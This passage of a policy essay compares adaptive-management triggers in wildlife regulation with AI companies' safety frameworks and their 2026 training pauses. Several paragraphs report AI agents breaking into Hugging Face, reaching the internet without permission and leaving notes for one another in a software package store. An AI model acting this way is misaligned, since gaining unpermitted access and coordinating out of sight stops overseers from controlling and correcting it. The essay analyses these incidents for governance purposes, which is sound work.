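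Officials then changed the comparison. The state adopted a new population model in 2013 and later enlarged the reference herd by adding an area with about 4,000 deer. By the winter of 2015–16, the Mesa had 6% more deer than at the baseline, while the enlarged reference herd had 24% more. The 18-point gap would exceed the threshold, but without the added area the gap would have been about one point. Sawyer and Nielson left the verdict for that winter blank in their table.

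The long-term trend is easier to interpret. From 2001 to 2016, deer on the Mesa declined by 36%, compared with 16% for the whole herd. A nearby winter range without gas development showed no significant trend over ten years. *Mule deer and energy development* reports that the Mesa's deer declined even though hunters took 45% fewer of them, and that the deer kept well away from the wells throughout. This is fairly good evidence that gas development contributed, although one comparison area can't rule out other local causes.

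The count crossed the threshold again in 2018. The agency had not learned from a decade of triggered responses which one to use. When a member of the public asked which of the many treatments had worked, an official replied, "I don't know how to measure success", according to Pinedale Roundup's *Sublette mule deer crash below matrix threshold*. Pinedale Roundup's *Sublette mule deer trigger PAPO wildlife matrix* reported a later count of 1,787 deer, 37% below the baseline.

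Another of the eight plans had a trigger that added almost nothing to the original commitment. Plum Creek, a timber company, agreed to fence all the badly damaged stretches of stream on its land within nine years. If it had fenced less than half of them by the sixth year, the plan required it to fence faster.

Nie and Schultz recommend that agencies make triggered actions enforceable, give them deadlines, and settle in advance who will design, pay for and interpret the monitoring. In a journal article from the same project, *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), they conclude that triggers can still make agencies more accountable, because they fix the points at which someone has to review the plan. At Pinedale, the trigger at least forced the BLM to present its response at a public meeting, where people could see that it proposed to change little.

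Much of the argument in these cases was about which side had the burden of proof. The Pacific Rivers Council, a conservation group, complained that under Plum Creek's plan scientists would have to show harm in noisy data from a small sample before anyone considered a remedy. Under the opposite rule, the company would have to show that conditions were still acceptable before it could continue. An AI developer faces the same choice when it decides whether to widen access or wait after a limited release produces unclear results.

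### Writing the decision down beforehand

A good trigger is no help if managers cannot learn what they need in time. Doremus argues in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that adaptive management makes sense only under three conditions: missing information must matter to the choice, managers must have a realistic prospect of getting it soon enough, and they must still be able to change course when they do. She sees a tension between the first two, because it is not obvious why managers who know so little that they need to learn by acting should expect to learn fast enough to correct their mistakes. In Chesapeake Bay, scientists thought it would take at least nine years to see how changes in farming affected the water.

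Institutions can also cause delays. American regulators can require factories and sewage works to measure the nutrients they discharge, but only when a permit comes up for renewal. Permits nominally last five years, but between 10% and 20% of them, depending on the region, were overdue for renewal.

Doremus wants agencies to write an analysis of what they expect to learn and how valuable it will be before they commit to adaptive management. For large programmes, outside experts should review the analysis, and the agency should revisit it periodically. She adds that the people who run the programme should not set its goals, since few members of the public can follow or attend technical meetings. This is a reasonable objection to leaving double-loop learning to insiders, and it applies strongly to an AI company whose own staff decide how much risk to strangers is acceptable.

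Johnson and Pine make a similar proposal as part of five reforms:

1. Before anyone calls a programme adaptive, staff answer the seven screening questions in writing. Colleagues trained in decision science review the answers, and a senior manager signs them and explains the choice.
2. Everyone gets some training in how to make decisions under uncertainty, including the senior administrators who approve programmes.
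3. The agency appoints a decision analyst, who keeps scientists, interest groups and managers working on the same decision and has no policy of their own to promote.
4. Each programme keeps a running record of its objectives, models, actions and results, with the reasons for every change.
5. Managers get credit in their performance reviews for changing course when the evidence calls for it.

Johnson and Pine expect written screening to eliminate most programmes that are adaptive in name only. They base the reforms on long experience and offer no data on agencies that have tried them, so the size of their effect is unknown. They warn that training will have little lasting effect if performance reviews keep rewarding consistency.

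The running record is probably the easiest of the five reforms for an AI company to copy. It could have preserved the reminder about a child's age in the pharmacy example. The fifth reform is harder because people can see the cost when an executive delays a profitable launch, but they may never see the harm that the delay prevents.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for severe risks. The April 2025 version bases its thresholds on what a model can do. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

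These are real conditions on a decision at a definite point, but they mainly concern what OpenAI finds before release. The language on later findings is looser. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company can re-evaluate a safety assessment if new data appear, but is not required to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company also has an incident response plan under which teams look for the root cause and contain the problem.

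Findings from use can therefore reach the people in charge, but that does not by itself trigger a decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but the executives who answer for revenue also make the final decision and can accept or reject the group's advice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The Columbia River plan had a similar gap, because its triggers led to measures that officials would choose later.

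The framework also contains an exemption. OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would first check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These limits matter, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the second limit with very weak ones. If every developer had the same exemption, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

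### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to come closer to tying findings to a decision. If a model's dangerous abilities outgrew the company's safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026, it removed its commitment to do this unilaterally.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that methods for measuring dangerous abilities had produced ambiguous results near its thresholds, and that some of the strongest safeguards would need help from governments, which had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training would not have helped anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports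 and says it will delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he worried that losing the old thresholds could let danger grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision.

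The argument about rivals is coherent, because a pause may not reduce total risk if it merely hands the lead to a less careful developer. But a company could use the same reasoning to excuse itself from any burdensome rule. The new condition also applies only to a company that thinks it is ahead. If three developers are close together and each believes another is ahead, none of them has to delay, however dangerous their models have become.

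| | Pinedale mule deer | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Deer fall 15% relative to the herd | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Leaders see significant catastrophic risk |
| Response | Mitigation, starting with the mildest | Safeguards before release or during development | Delay development |
| Who decides | BLM, in consultation with gas companies | OpenAI's management | Anthropic's leaders |
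| Way out | Drilling changes are only recommended | A rival releases without comparable safeguards | Anthropic is not ahead |

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff also had to assess each research job before restarting it. The tighter security caused significant costs and delays.

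OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

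Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

| Measure | What prompted it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | Break-in at Hugging Face | After two weeks |
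| OpenAI's hold on its largest run, August | Break-in at Hugging Face | When smaller runs give enough evidence |
| OpenAI's pause, September | A model gained internet access | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | No incident | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's hold on general release of new frontier models | Weaknesses in its misuse filters | When the filters improve |
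| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Each new frontier model | After 14 days |

Most of these measures were discretionary. Neither company said it paused because a measurement had crossed a published limit. OpenAI's first pause is the least clear case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its whole framework. If a model had reached that threshold, as the headline suggests, the existing rules would have required safeguards during development. But those rules did not specify how long training should stop or what evidence would allow it to resume. OpenAI also had not cited a pre-set trigger for its earlier pause of the long-running model.

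Discretion lets leaders stop work for any good reason, so they can respond to surprises. Nobody drafting rules in early 2026, for example, is likely to have foreseen agents leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages. A rule with a badly chosen threshold can also raise false alarms, as the deer counts show. The pauses cost money, so they are evidence that companies will sometimes act on bad news without a rule that forces them to.

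But some of the important events were foreseeable. OpenAI could have had a rule that any unplanned connection to the internet stops a run until a named person outside the research team approves a restart. Some of its agents had reached the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the rule would have applied in time. In September OpenAI did roughly what such a rule would have required. That was a clear change in behaviour after a failure, and a written standing rule would make OpenAI more likely to keep doing it after a change of staff or under a launch deadline. The 35-second switch can halt a model quickly, but a person still has to order the halt.

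Like the yearly duck-hunting rules, the new stage reviews guarantee a decision at each step, although the outcome still depends on the reviewers' judgement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, also a rule set in advance, gives staff time to look for problems before the model helps to build its successor, but it ends on schedule whatever they find. It would be a trigger if Anthropic also named the findings that would extend it. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment, so the company could list beforehand what it hopes to discover during each wait and publish how often it succeeded.

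The six-week pretraining delay probably does little to postpone danger. In a response to Amodei's announcement, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of the progress toward the next model does too. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix security weaknesses before training starts, since they might otherwise last through the whole run. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which weaknesses Anthropic meant to fix and whether it would have waited longer if it had not fixed them by January.

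Nie and Schultz consider the pursuit of discretion one of the most universal biases of government agencies, and companies have at least as much reason to want it. The difference is that a citizen can sue an agency for breaking its own plan. California's SB 53 makes companies' plans partly enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain material changes within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. A court could easily determine whether a company had halted a run within an hour of an unplanned internet connection, but would have much more trouble deciding whether it had "sufficiently minimized" a risk.
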